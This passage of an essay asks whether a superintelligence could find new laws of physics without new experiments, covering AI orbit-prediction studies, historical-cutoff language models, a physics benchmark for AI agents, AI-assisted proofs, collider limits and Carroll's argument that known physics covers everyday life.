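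Nobody in the exchange calculated the lengths of the two theories, so we don't know which is shorter. I don't expect the answer to support the three-frame claim, because to predict a video, the superintelligence also needs rules that connect the law of gravity to the pixels: that there is a planet, that an apple is falling towards it, that light bounces off the apple into a lens, and that the camera turns the light into numbers. One commenter argued that these rules take many more bits than the laws do, and that an ideal reasoner might therefore prefer more complicated laws with simpler connecting rules.

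Other commenters guessed that the laws would fit in a kilobyte and the connecting rules in about a megabyte. If they are right and each frame compresses to 100 kilobytes, the superintelligence can store all three frames in 300 kilobytes, which is much less than the physics and optics would take. A shallow theory, such as "a red patch moves down by a growing amount", would rank far above the full theory. The full theory gives a shorter description only when the same rules explain a great deal of varied video. One commenter thought a gigabyte might be enough. The connecting rules add about the same length to Newton's theory as to Einstein's, so they do not affect which of the two ranks higher, but they keep both far down the list while there is little data.

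### The size of the difference

Even if the superintelligence had both theories in mind, it could tell them apart only if their predictions differed visibly. Near an object of mass M and radius r, relativistic corrections to gravity have a relative size of about GM/rc², where G is Newton's constant and c is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface this is about 7 parts in 10 billion. Over a fall of 2.2 centimetres, the correction is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, roughly a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If one pixel covers a millimetre, the difference is more than 60 million times smaller than a pixel.

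Detecting the correction would be even harder than this suggests, because the superintelligence doesn't know the Earth's mass. It would have to measure the strength of gravity from the same video, and a correction that made everything fall very slightly faster would look like slightly stronger gravity. The webcam couldn't even distinguish Newton's inverse-square law from a constant pull. Gravity gets stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre, but over this fall that adds only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres to the distance, which is also less than the width of an atom.

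Astronomers found the difference by looking at the Sun, where the corrections are about 3,000 times larger. General relativity predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Astronomers confirmed it by photographing stars close to the Sun during an eclipse. Mercury is farther from the Sun and the effect on its orbit is small, only about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, but the planet completes about 415 orbits in a century and the drift accumulates. It adds up to 43 arcseconds a century, which astronomers could detect because they had recorded the planet's position for generations. (titotal gives 38, which is a little low.)

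Urbain Le Verrier announced the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in 1859, 56 years before Einstein explained it with general relativity. A better physicist could in principle have explained it sooner without new instruments. But the anomaly alone could be explained by either an undiscovered planet or a new law of gravity. Le Verrier proposed a planet close to the Sun, and astronomers spent decades looking for it. His proposal was sensible because the same reasoning had led him to Neptune. A superintelligence confined to today's records might find similar anomalies that we have overlooked or dismissed as errors, but it might be equally unable to choose between explanations.

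### A model that could predict orbits

Researchers have tried smaller versions of this problem on real AI systems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict where the planets would go next. It predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score.

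Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had found Newton's law. They trained it further on correct examples to predict the force on a planet, then used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, not on distance. An orbit around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so the researchers had given the model two correct forces from each test system, but this did not help enough. When they gave a much simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

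They also ran a small test on three leading language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. All three models had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law, but they failed to recognise that it applied.

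*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains much of what went wrong in the orbit experiment. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so it had to learn from scratch that label 3,000 is close to label 3,001, and it never learned this accurately. Without a good map of space, it could not calculate distances or a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead gave their own transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added a little random noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

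What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, its internal activity almost perfectly encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits, but encoded the force less well. It encoded the force almost perfectly when it was given only the last two positions. Two are enough for Newton's method because they fix where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The version that used ellipses predicted better over long stretches, so a researcher judging by accuracy would have chosen it over the version that used Newton's force.

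This is a measurable case of underdetermination. The orbits fit both accounts, and the researchers determined which one the network would find by restricting its input. They call this restriction a minimal assumption, but they chose it because they already knew that Newton's laws have that form. They also had to know about force to look for it inside the network, which did not produce an equation by itself. An earlier system that Vafa and colleagues discuss did recover the law of gravity from orbital data, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

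These results do not establish a limit on what a superintelligence could do. The training rewarded accurate predictions and penalised complexity only slightly. A reasoner that used minimum description length would have chosen one short formula over five strange ones. But the experiments do show that a system can predict a phenomenon very accurately without having found the law behind it, so good predictions from an AI are weak evidence that it has discovered new physics.

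### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious test in February 2026. A language model would be trained only on text written by 1911, to see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups have tried something similar and none has succeeded so far, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in Nature.

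The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it the clues that led to modern physics. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that wave theory cannot explain. Another was Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift who cannot tell whether they feel gravity or acceleration. One answer described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model did not develop this idea, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics books.

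In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models cannot make such discoveries. He distinguishes deduction from premises, induction from many cases, and abduction, which means thinking up a new explanation. He argues that Einstein must have relied on abduction, because he had too few data for induction and nobody can deduce a theory's basic assumptions, and that language models lack this ability by their structure. The historical part is persuasive, and it gives Yudkowsky some support, since it means that a human found general relativity with very little new data. But Einstein started from two centuries of refined physics, which is far more than a video of an apple. The claim about language models' structure looks weaker, because in May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for about 80 years. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one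 of the researchers behind the orbit study, called the result real conceptual progress, although he thought it drew on ideas already in the literature.

The historical models are also too weak for their failures to mean much. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several of them on school science questions. GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, got 24 percent on the harder set, where guessing would get about 25. The best historical model got 36 percent, and a modern model less than a third of its size got 52. The questions' modern wording puts the old models at some disadvantage, but a model that cannot pass a school science test was unlikely to find general relativity.

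That best model was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* announced plans for a considerably larger model. Greater size will not stop later information from leaking into the training text, which happens when libraries misdate books or modern editors add notes to old ones. Luo and colleagues report that talkie can name the American president of 1936, and 张 reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly. If such a model produced general relativity, its developers would first have to rule out that its training text described the theory.

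Luo and colleagues tried to build a cleaner model, with a cutoff of 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editorial details from the text, and when they taught the model to answer questions, they allowed only answers made almost entirely of words from the old source documents. They do not claim to have removed every leak, and the filtered collection came to just 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about a fifth of what talkie used. Researchers can't get around this shortage by using a modern model, because *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a model to behave as if it lived in an earlier year does not reliably remove its later knowledge. For now, the models strong enough to make the test interesting have been trained on text that includes the later physics.

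## Why new laws wait for experiments, and what AI has done so far

Physics research is thought-limited if a good enough mind could finish it without any new measurements. Deriving the consequences of a law, calculating a number and finding a mistake in an argument are thought-limited. Research is data-limited if it has to wait for a measurement that nobody has made. Deciding which of two laws is true is data-limited when both fit every observation so far.

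Discovering a law usually takes both thinking and observation. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea about falling bodies to general relativity in 1915. Astronomers then had to wait until 1919 for a suitable eclipse to check how much the Sun bends starlight. A superintelligence might have worked out the theory in an afternoon, but it would still have had to wait for the eclipse to test it.

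AI systems are now very good at some thought-limited physics, so we can look at what they have and have not achieved with that ability.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 research problems from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. The answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Some contributors sent in unpublished results from their notes. More often, they altered a problem from one of their recent papers so that it had a different answer. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem within about a day, while a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would take much longer.

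One of the problems asks for the Page time of a particular black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come back out. An earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. A physicist would have to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and write a program to solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they break down. One of the paper's own authors needed about a day to do this.

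The researchers gave the problems to five AI agents, each a language model with software that lets it write and run programs. The agents got no hints and had up to eight hours for most problems. The researchers tested each agent once with web search and once without, and graded only the final answers.

| Model | Correct with web search (of 50) | Correct without (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
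| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Running GPT-6 Astra with web search cost $116 for the whole set, or about $2.33 per problem. Most of the agents did about as well without web search, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

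*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra's initial score was lower, at nearly 90 percent. The physicists then showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. They checked their work and corrected the subtle errors they found. Astra's answers turned out to be right in every disputed case.

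Errors in tests seem to be common. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on six widely used physics tests. Only 12 contained a real physics error. After the researchers fixed the questions, scores that had been as low as 30 percent rose to as much as 94 percent. Errors in the tests make it hard to tell how fast the models have improved. The Decoder reports that about a year before *TheoPhysEval*, a leading model got only 9.1 percent on CritPt, another set of unpublished research problems, but some of the difference between the two results may come from the tests.

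The one problem that Astra failed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either. Chandra and colleagues compare it to a researcher working out the physics behind slightly imprecise data, so it is perhaps the problem most like finding a law. But the solution also relies on some play on the wording of the question, and one trick question doesn't establish a general weakness.

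The other 49 results don't show that Astra can do a theoretical physicist's whole job. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to extend a known result. Before that work can start, someone has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it, and turn the question into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one is too hard, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. The researchers say they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce and extend published physics, provides similar evidence, since the remaining failures involve missing arguments and the structure of theories as well as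 algebra.

### The proof that Yang–Mills theory exists

In October 2026 AI also settled an old question about the foundations of known physics. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills had written down a type of theory that turned out to describe the three fundamental forces other than gravity. Physicists use these theories with well-tested approximations and computer simulations. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physicist's blog 4 gravitons, explains that nobody had proved that the full theory makes mathematical sense without the approximations. Mathematicians had proved this only for simpler theories.

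On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof about pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The theory contains the carriers of the strong force but no quarks. A committee of five experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, then examined the proof.

A computer can check that a formal proof is valid. According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, it is harder to tell whether the theorem proved is the one that was announced. OpenAI's original theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the construction passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

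This is a great achievement in mathematics, and it gives physicists a firmer basis for a theory they already used, but it doesn't add a law of physics. Physicists had calculated the proton's mass from the theory of the strong force long before October 2026, and the result hasn't changed. A proof that a theory is consistent also can't establish that nature follows it. The simpler theories that mathematicians had dealt with earlier are consistent too, and they don't describe our universe. Pure Yang–Mills theory doesn't either, because our universe contains quarks.

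Physicists might have learned more about new laws from a proof that the theory was inconsistent, because different laws would then have to apply at very short distances. They already suspect that quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, becomes inconsistent if applied at unlimited energies. Its predictions are still very accurate because, as an effective theory, it only has to work within a limited range of energies.

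OpenAI also submitted what it described as a completion of the Standard Model. The committee released this on 25 November without assessing it. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a critic who objects that the construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it has no Higgs field.

### How physicists use AI

Physicists who work with AI mostly say it helps them with calculations. Juan Maldacena, one of the best-known theorists of quantum gravity, told Kagan-Kans that he uses it to search the literature and do calculations, and that more and more physicists find it useful for calculations that used to be too long. He acknowledged OpenAI's models in two papers this year. Edward Witten, the most cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Another physicist reported that Claude took ten hours to reproduce the core of his PhD thesis,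 which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand.

Andreas Karch, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, keeps AI agents running around the clock. He contributed one of the faulty solutions to *TheoPhysEval*, and he now has Astra check one of his old papers every day. It comments on nearly all of them. OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription, which may bias him in its favor, although he is also admitting to mistakes in his own work.

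Suvrat Raju, one of the organisers of *TheoPhysEval*, told Kagan-Kans that he slept badly for a couple of nights after learning how well the agents had done. He does not plan a second version of the test. The contributors had supplied the hardest problems they could, and he thinks it has "kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations". A harder test would have to use open research questions, which nobody has answered.

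AI has also contributed to new results. Andrew Strominger of Harvard was unimpressed by his early experiments with ChatGPT, according to Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). He and his colleagues later used it to study how gluons, the carriers of the strong force, scatter off one another. They had worked out the formulas by hand for up to six particles, but the expressions were quickly getting longer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number of particles. Another version of the model then found a proof in about 12 hours.

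Giorgio Parisi, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on disordered systems, and Francesco Zamponi had a similar experience. They had noticed an unexplained mathematical relationship in the physics of jamming, in which grains pack so tightly that they lock in place. Skuse (2026), in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*, reports that a decade later they explained it with Claude's help and without a radical new theory.

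Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked on the definition of the Standard Model. Physicists often calculate by treating forces as small corrections, but this fails for quantities such as the proton's mass. For these, they can replace space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice. The weak force makes this difficult because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, and the most natural way to put a left-handed particle on a lattice also produces an unwanted right-handed partner. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), others had found a way to remove the partner, but part of the method had been missing for more than 25 years. Craig had a strategy for supplying the missing part but could not prove that it worked in every case he needed. GPT-6 Astra took the lead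 on the detailed proof. Craig, then a visiting scientist at OpenAI, described the work in the company's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, and he calls the result a candidate definition.

Strominger, Parisi and Craig all started from equations that physicists already had. Their results are consequences of known physics that nobody had worked out before, or ways of stating that physics properly. As of early December 2026, nobody had reported an AI discovering a new law of nature.

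AI agents have meanwhile solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The need for experiments may partly explain why AI has achieved less in physics, since a mathematician can finish a proof without a laboratory. But developers can also train models more easily on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and the agents' poor choice of problems, which Chandra and colleagues describe, would hold back physics even if experimental results were available immediately. A superintelligence would by definition choose problems at least as well as the best physicists, but it would still need the experiments.

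### A collider 2,500 light years round

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the most powerful particle accelerator ever built, collides protons with a total energy of 13.6 trillion electronvolts (13.6 TeV). The Planck energy, at which quantum gravity should become strong, is about 9 × 10¹⁴ times greater. In a circular collider, magnets bend the protons' path, and the maximum proton energy is proportional to the strength of the magnets times the radius of the ring. Reaching the Planck energy with the same magnets would therefore require a ring about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ kilometres around, or roughly 2,500 light years, compared with 27 kilometres for the present one.

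A proton would lose nearly all its energy long before completing a lap of this ring, because protons radiate energy when magnets bend their path. A superintelligence could design stronger magnets or a different type of accelerator, but even with magnets a thousand times stronger, the ring would still be 2.5 light years around, and the protons would radiate even more energy.

New laws may appear at much lower energies than this. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, physicists could work out by thought alone that a collider of about its energy would find something, though not what it would be. Without a Higgs boson or a substitute for it, the equations of the Standard Model gave impossible probabilities, greater than one, for some collisions at around 1 TeV.

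Physicists have no such guarantee for the next discovery. With the Higgs boson included, the equations give sensible probabilities up to energies far beyond any planned machine. Since 2012, they have found dozens of new particles made of quarks, but no new fundamental one. CERN planned to shut down the collider in mid-2026 for about four years, for an upgrade that will greatly increase the number of collisions but barely raise their energy.

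AI can worsen the imbalance between theories and tests in quantum gravity. The black hole in the Page time problem sits in anti-de Sitter space, a kind of space that theorists like because it makes calculations easier. Our universe isn't that kind of space, so astronomers can't check the answer against a real black hole. Among the results that experts obtained with the help of agents, Chandra and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof about the Veneziano amplitude, a formula from string theory. The proof concerns a condition that keeps probabilities from coming out negative. It removes a possible objection to the formula, but string theory's rivals remain possible, and nobody has an experiment that would distinguish between them. If a theorist can get a correct calculation for a few dollars, more proposals about quantum gravity will probably appear, and physicists will be no better able to test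 them.

### Laws that fit on a postcard

A superintelligence might not need all this equipment, because the fundamental laws seem to be short. The equation of the Standard Model fits on a mug sold in CERN's visitor shop, and Einstein's equation for gravity takes up one line. If the missing laws are equally short, the argument goes, a superintelligence could go through the possible laws of that length, discard those that are inconsistent or disagree with existing measurements, and see what remained. Einstein found general relativity with very little new data, which is evidence that something like this can work.

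There are about 10¹⁴⁸ ways to fill a postcard with 100 symbols from a set of 30, and a search for new laws has to find the right one. Nearly all are gibberish that a clever search would skip, but the existing data may not narrow the rest down to one. Competing theories that differ from known physics only at energies nobody has reached will all agree with every measurement in the archives, so checking them more carefully against old data does not help.

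The postcard also leaves out the values of about 19 constants in the Standard Model's equation, including the masses of most of its particles. There are more if neutrino masses are included. No one knows how to derive these values, so experimenters had to measure each one. A mind that somehow guessed the equation in 1900 would still not have known how heavy an electron is compared with a muon, a similar but heavier particle. A deeper law might determine all these numbers, and a theory that got 19 of them right without any adjustment would be very convincing, even before a new experiment. Finding such a theory is perhaps the best hope for a discovery by thought alone. Physicists have looked for one for about fifty years without success, but they may have failed only because they are not clever enough.

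In 1974, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a short, elegant theory that fit the known facts. It unites the three forces of the Standard Model in a single mathematical structure called SU(5), and it explains more neatly than the Standard Model why the electron's charge is exactly opposite to the proton's. It also implies that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most about 10³¹ years.

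Physicists couldn't wait that long for a single proton to decay, so they watched many at once. A few thousand tonnes of water contain about 10³³ protons, so if the theory was right, about a hundred should decay every year. In the 1980s physicists built huge tanks of water underground, surrounded them with light detectors, and saw no decays. That ruled out the simplest version of the theory. A superintelligence in 1974 might well have had the same idea as Georgi and Glashow and found it just as attractive, but it would have needed the water tanks to find out that the idea was wrong.

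The critic of OpenAI's unassessed material says that it, too, contains an SU(5) construction. Even a flawless proof that such a theory exists mathematically would not revive the 1974 model, because experiments still have not seen the proton decay it predicts.

### Evidence that nobody has noticed

Physicists may already have recorded the effects of an unknown law without noticing. In 2007, astronomers searching old data from a radio telescope in Australia found an extremely bright flash, lasting a few milliseconds, that the telescope had recorded in 2001. It was the first known fast radio burst, and astronomers have since detected thousands. A superintelligence could reread every public archive in physics and astronomy more thoroughly than any human, and it might find several overlooked signals like this one.

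The search for new laws is already getting faster. When a collider produces a result that doesn't fit the Standard Model, theorists rush to explain it, a practice they jokingly call "ambulance chasing". They propose a new particle, simulate what it would do, and check whether it reproduces the anomaly without contradicting other measurements. OpenAI Academy reports that this could take a graduate student weeks, and that a group of physicists now uses OpenAI's models to help build and test these explanations. Cosmologists are trying transfer learning, in which a network reuses what it learned from one task to do another. The News International's *Scientists say AI can find new Physics faster but not without risks* (2026) describes a study of whether this reduces the effort needed to investigate alternatives to the standard theory of the universe.

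Old data could also contain evidence for a kind of law that nobody has looked for. In standard physics, the initial state of the universe and the laws of motion fix the probabilities of everything that happens later. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2026) considers theories in which the probabilities also depend on the whole path the universe takes, so that it tends to follow some paths rather than others. Someone could invent a theory like this to fit any history, so Kent proposes to judge them by minimum description length, which counts the length of the theory as well as the length of the data described using it. A simple extra rule could gain some credence this way, but a rule that specified the path of every galaxy could not. He thinks recent hints that dark energy varies make the search more worthwhile.

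A superintelligence would be much better than we are at a search like this, but archives contain only what somebody chose to record. At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons can cross up to 40 million times a second, and the large detectors keep the full data from only about one crossing in ten thousand. Automatic filters, which physicists designed around the particles they expected to find, discard the rest within moments. If the evidence for a new particle was in a discarded collision, a superintelligence could not recover it, and the collider would have to run again with different filters.

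Anomalies are also often mistakes. In 2011 physicists in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and theorists wrote many papers to explain the result. The cause was a badly connected cable. A superintelligence with only the published data might have suspected a fault, but someone would still have had to inspect the equipment to find it.

### Experiments designed by AI

A superintelligence could also work out which measurements are worth making and how to make them more cheaply. The physicist Mario Krenn has pursued this idea for about a decade. He began in Vienna, where he wrote a program that combines optical components into new quantum experiments. He later worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on detectors of gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that colliding black holes send out.

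Existing gravitational-wave detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down two long arms, and compare them when they return. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by much less than the width of a proton. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari started their program with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other components, whose settings it could adjust continuously. The program simulated the arrangement's sensitivity, changed the settings to improve it, and repeated this many times. Some of the resulting designs looked strange to experts. In simulations under realistic constraints, the best ones outperformed the leading human design for next-generation detectors, and for some kinds of source they would observe a volume of space up to 50 times as large.

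Researchers are increasingly using AI to design physics experiments. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* reports that an international team has found AI remarkably useful for this. Leong (2026) writes in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* that AI-generated layouts outperform those of human engineers.

The design programs use simulations based on known physics, so each new detector design is a consequence of known laws that nobody had worked out. The design work is thought-limited, but it can make data-limited work much faster. A detector that observes 50 times the volume may record in one year what would otherwise have taken 50. But someone has to build it first, and nobody has built any of the new gravitational-wave detectors. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026), a Greek report on AI's success with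 difficult physics problems, also stresses that theories still need experimental confirmation.

Experiments don't always need high energies. The original Standard Model treated neutrinos as massless, but in 1998 physicists learned from a detector in Japan, a tank of water under a mountain, that neutrinos have mass. Low-energy experiments have also weakened the case for dynamical collapse models, which change quantum theory so that large objects cannot stay in two places at once. Kent reports that experiments have ruled out so much of the range in which the most studied of these models could be true that those models are very probably wrong.

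### Testing quantum gravity on a table

In 2017 Sougato Bose and his colleagues, and independently Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed a way to test whether gravity is quantum using two tiny objects in a laboratory. The test would not need high energies.

The experimenters would put each object into a superposition, a quantum state that combines two positions. The objects must be close enough to attract each other by gravity but shielded from every other influence. Because each object has two possible positions, there are four combinations, and the gravitational attraction differs between them. If gravity follows quantum rules, the phase of each combination, which says where it is in its wave-like cycle, shifts by about:

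φ = Gm²t / ħd

Here m is the mass of each object, d is the distance between them in that combination, t is how long they interact, G is Newton's constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The combination with the smallest d shifts most. Once the shifts differ enough, the objects are entangled, which means measurements on them are correlated in a way that no separate description of each object can explain.

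Bose and his colleagues suggested using two objects of about 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms each, which would come within 0.2 millimetres of each other for about 2.5 seconds. These numbers give a phase of about 0.8 radians, which is large enough to detect because ħ is so small that it makes up for the weakness of gravity between the objects. The experiment doesn't need to reach the Planck energy.

The argument then uses a theorem from quantum information theory that two objects cannot become entangled if they interact only through something classical. If the experimenters find entanglement and have ruled out every other force, gravity would seem not to be classical.

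Kent says that the experiments are not feasible with present technology, though they are much closer to being feasible than earlier proposals that relied on effects at the Planck energy. The objects would be many millions of times heavier than the molecules and clusters of atoms that physicists have so far put in two places at once, and a single stray air molecule could ruin the result. A superintelligence could probably help a great deal with problems like these, since they are engineering problems within known physics.

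Physicists also disagree about what the result would mean. The theorem applies only if gravity passes from one object to the other through a field, which someone could deny. Kent thinks the early hope for a definitive test with almost no extra assumptions was too optimistic. He still expects the experiments to confirm or refute the most interesting known alternatives to quantum gravity, in which a classical gravitational field acts on quantum matter. Simpler versions of the experiments, which should be possible sooner, would test some of these alternatives.

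If the objects did not become entangled, the result would count against every standard theory of quantum gravity, and physicists would have found the limits of a basic assumption without a giant collider. Entanglement would be strong new evidence that gravity is quantum. But all the standard theories predict it, so physicists would still not know which of them is true.

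## What new physics could change in practice

Suppose a superintelligence has run the experiments and found a new law of nature. It can use that law to build something only if the law makes a noticeable difference under conditions the superintelligence can create. Physicists have already tested matter under most of the conditions in which people live and work. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that these tests are good enough to conclude that we know all the laws underlying everyday life. His argument depends on how effective theories work.

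### Why a theory can be accurate without being final

An engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe without knowing anything about quarks. The molecules affect the flow only through a few numbers she can measure, such as the water's density and viscosity. Her equations fail at distances close to the size of a molecule, where water no longer behaves as a smooth fluid, but no discovery about quarks will make them wrong for pipes.

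Particle physicists do the same with energy. Seeing finer detail takes a probe with a shorter wavelength, and so with more energy. They therefore choose an energy Λ, the cutoff, and describe only what happens below it. Heavier particles or stranger laws above the cutoff affect this description in two ways. They shift quantities such as masses and charges, which experimenters have to measure anyway, and they add extra terms to the equations. In a process with energy E, a typical extra term changes the result by a fraction of roughly:

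(E/Λ)²

If new particles become important at 10¹¹ electronvolts, they change a chemical reaction with an energy of 10 electronvolts by about one part in 10²⁰.

An effective theory can also indicate where it will fail. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described a type of radioactive decay as four particles meeting at a single point. The interaction in his theory gets stronger with energy, and the theory breaks down at around 10¹¹ electronvolts. Physicists later found the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force, at 8 × 10¹⁰ and 9 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts. Koberinski calls this a classic example in *The breakdown of effective field theory in particle physics*.

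Newton's theory of gravity did not indicate where it would fail. Carroll points out that it could have failed where gravity was very strong or very weak, at high speeds, or for antimatter, and that only observation could tell. Physicists now have an effective theory of gravity too. According to *Gravitons and Pions* (2019), it is a quantum version of general relativity that works at ordinary energies, although nobody knows what replaces it near the Planck energy.

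### Carroll's argument

Carroll's conclusion covers the energies, densities and temperatures that people normally encounter. He includes sunlight and the nuclear reactions that produce it, and leaves out black holes, the early universe and dark matter.

Carroll begins by assuming that the laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory. Steven Weinberg gave the main reason for this in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?* He thought it very likely that any quantum theory that obeys special relativity at low energies, and in which distant experiments do not affect each other, would look like a quantum field theory at those energies, whatever it looked like at higher ones. He had no rigorous proof. If Weinberg was right, the final theory could involve strings or something stranger without changing Carroll's argument.

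The Standard Model, together with general relativity where gravity is fairly weak, is an effective theory that fits all the everyday data. Carroll calls this combination the Core Theory, a name he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek. Wilczek writes in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that physicists have tested it far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering requires. The energies per particle show how large the margin is. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electronvolts, and a fusion reaction between two kinds of hydrogen releases about 18 million. Carroll sets the upper limit of everyday life at 10⁹ electronvolts to be safe, and colliders have thoroughly explored collisions between individual particles up to about 10¹¹.

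Within this framework, the Core Theory could be wrong about everyday life only if the known particles behave differently from what it predicts or if there are additional particles and forces. Carroll rules out the first possibility because the extra terms in the equations are too small. Even at 10⁹ electronvolts, they should change results by only about one part in 10,000, and experiments have also placed limits on them.

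He uses crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, to rule out additional particles. Suppose an unknown particle X can bounce off an electron. Crossing symmetry relates the probability of this to the probability that an electron and its antiparticle destroy each other and produce an X and an anti-X. A collider can therefore make any particle that acts noticeably on ordinary matter.

A collider can provide evidence of X without detecting it directly, because X would give heavier particles an additional way to decay and so make them decay faster. Physicists at CERN measured the decay of the Z boson very precisely in the 1990s and expressed the result as a number of neutrino types. The Standard Model has three, and they got 2.984, with an uncertainty of 0.008. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts interacts with ordinary matter as strongly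 as neutrinos do. The measurement is most direct for particles that a Z boson can decay into, so the argument also needs other collider searches. The limit is very strict because neutrinos rarely interact with matter. Trillions of them pass through a person's body every second, but only about one interacts with an atom there in a lifetime.

Particles too heavy for colliders to make could still be drifting around us, but there can't be many of them, or astronomers would have noticed their gravity. If each has an energy of 10¹¹ electronvolts, a litre of space in the Solar System contains at most about three of them, compared with about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules in a litre of water.

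The remaining possibility is a force that acts too weakly on single particles for a collider to detect, but adds up in large objects, as gravity does. Physicists have looked for such forces by measuring the attraction between objects of different composition. Carroll gives these rough limits:

| Range of the force | Greatest strength that experiments allow |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre or more | A thousandth of gravity |
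| 0.1 millimetres | About the same as gravity |
| 1 micrometre | A billion times gravity, or 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism |
| The size of an atom | A millionth of electromagnetism |

Gravity between small objects is so weak that stray electric forces would overwhelm a new force a billion times as strong.

Carroll infers that undiscovered particles are too short-lived, too weakly interacting or too rare to affect daily life. He thinks they will also be useless for technology, because people would either need a multi-billion-dollar accelerator to make them or have no practical way to manipulate them. By his reckoning, the most recently discovered particle with a technological use is arguably the pion, found in 1947. Even quantum computers rely on laws that physicists have known for more than half a century.

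### Where the argument could fail

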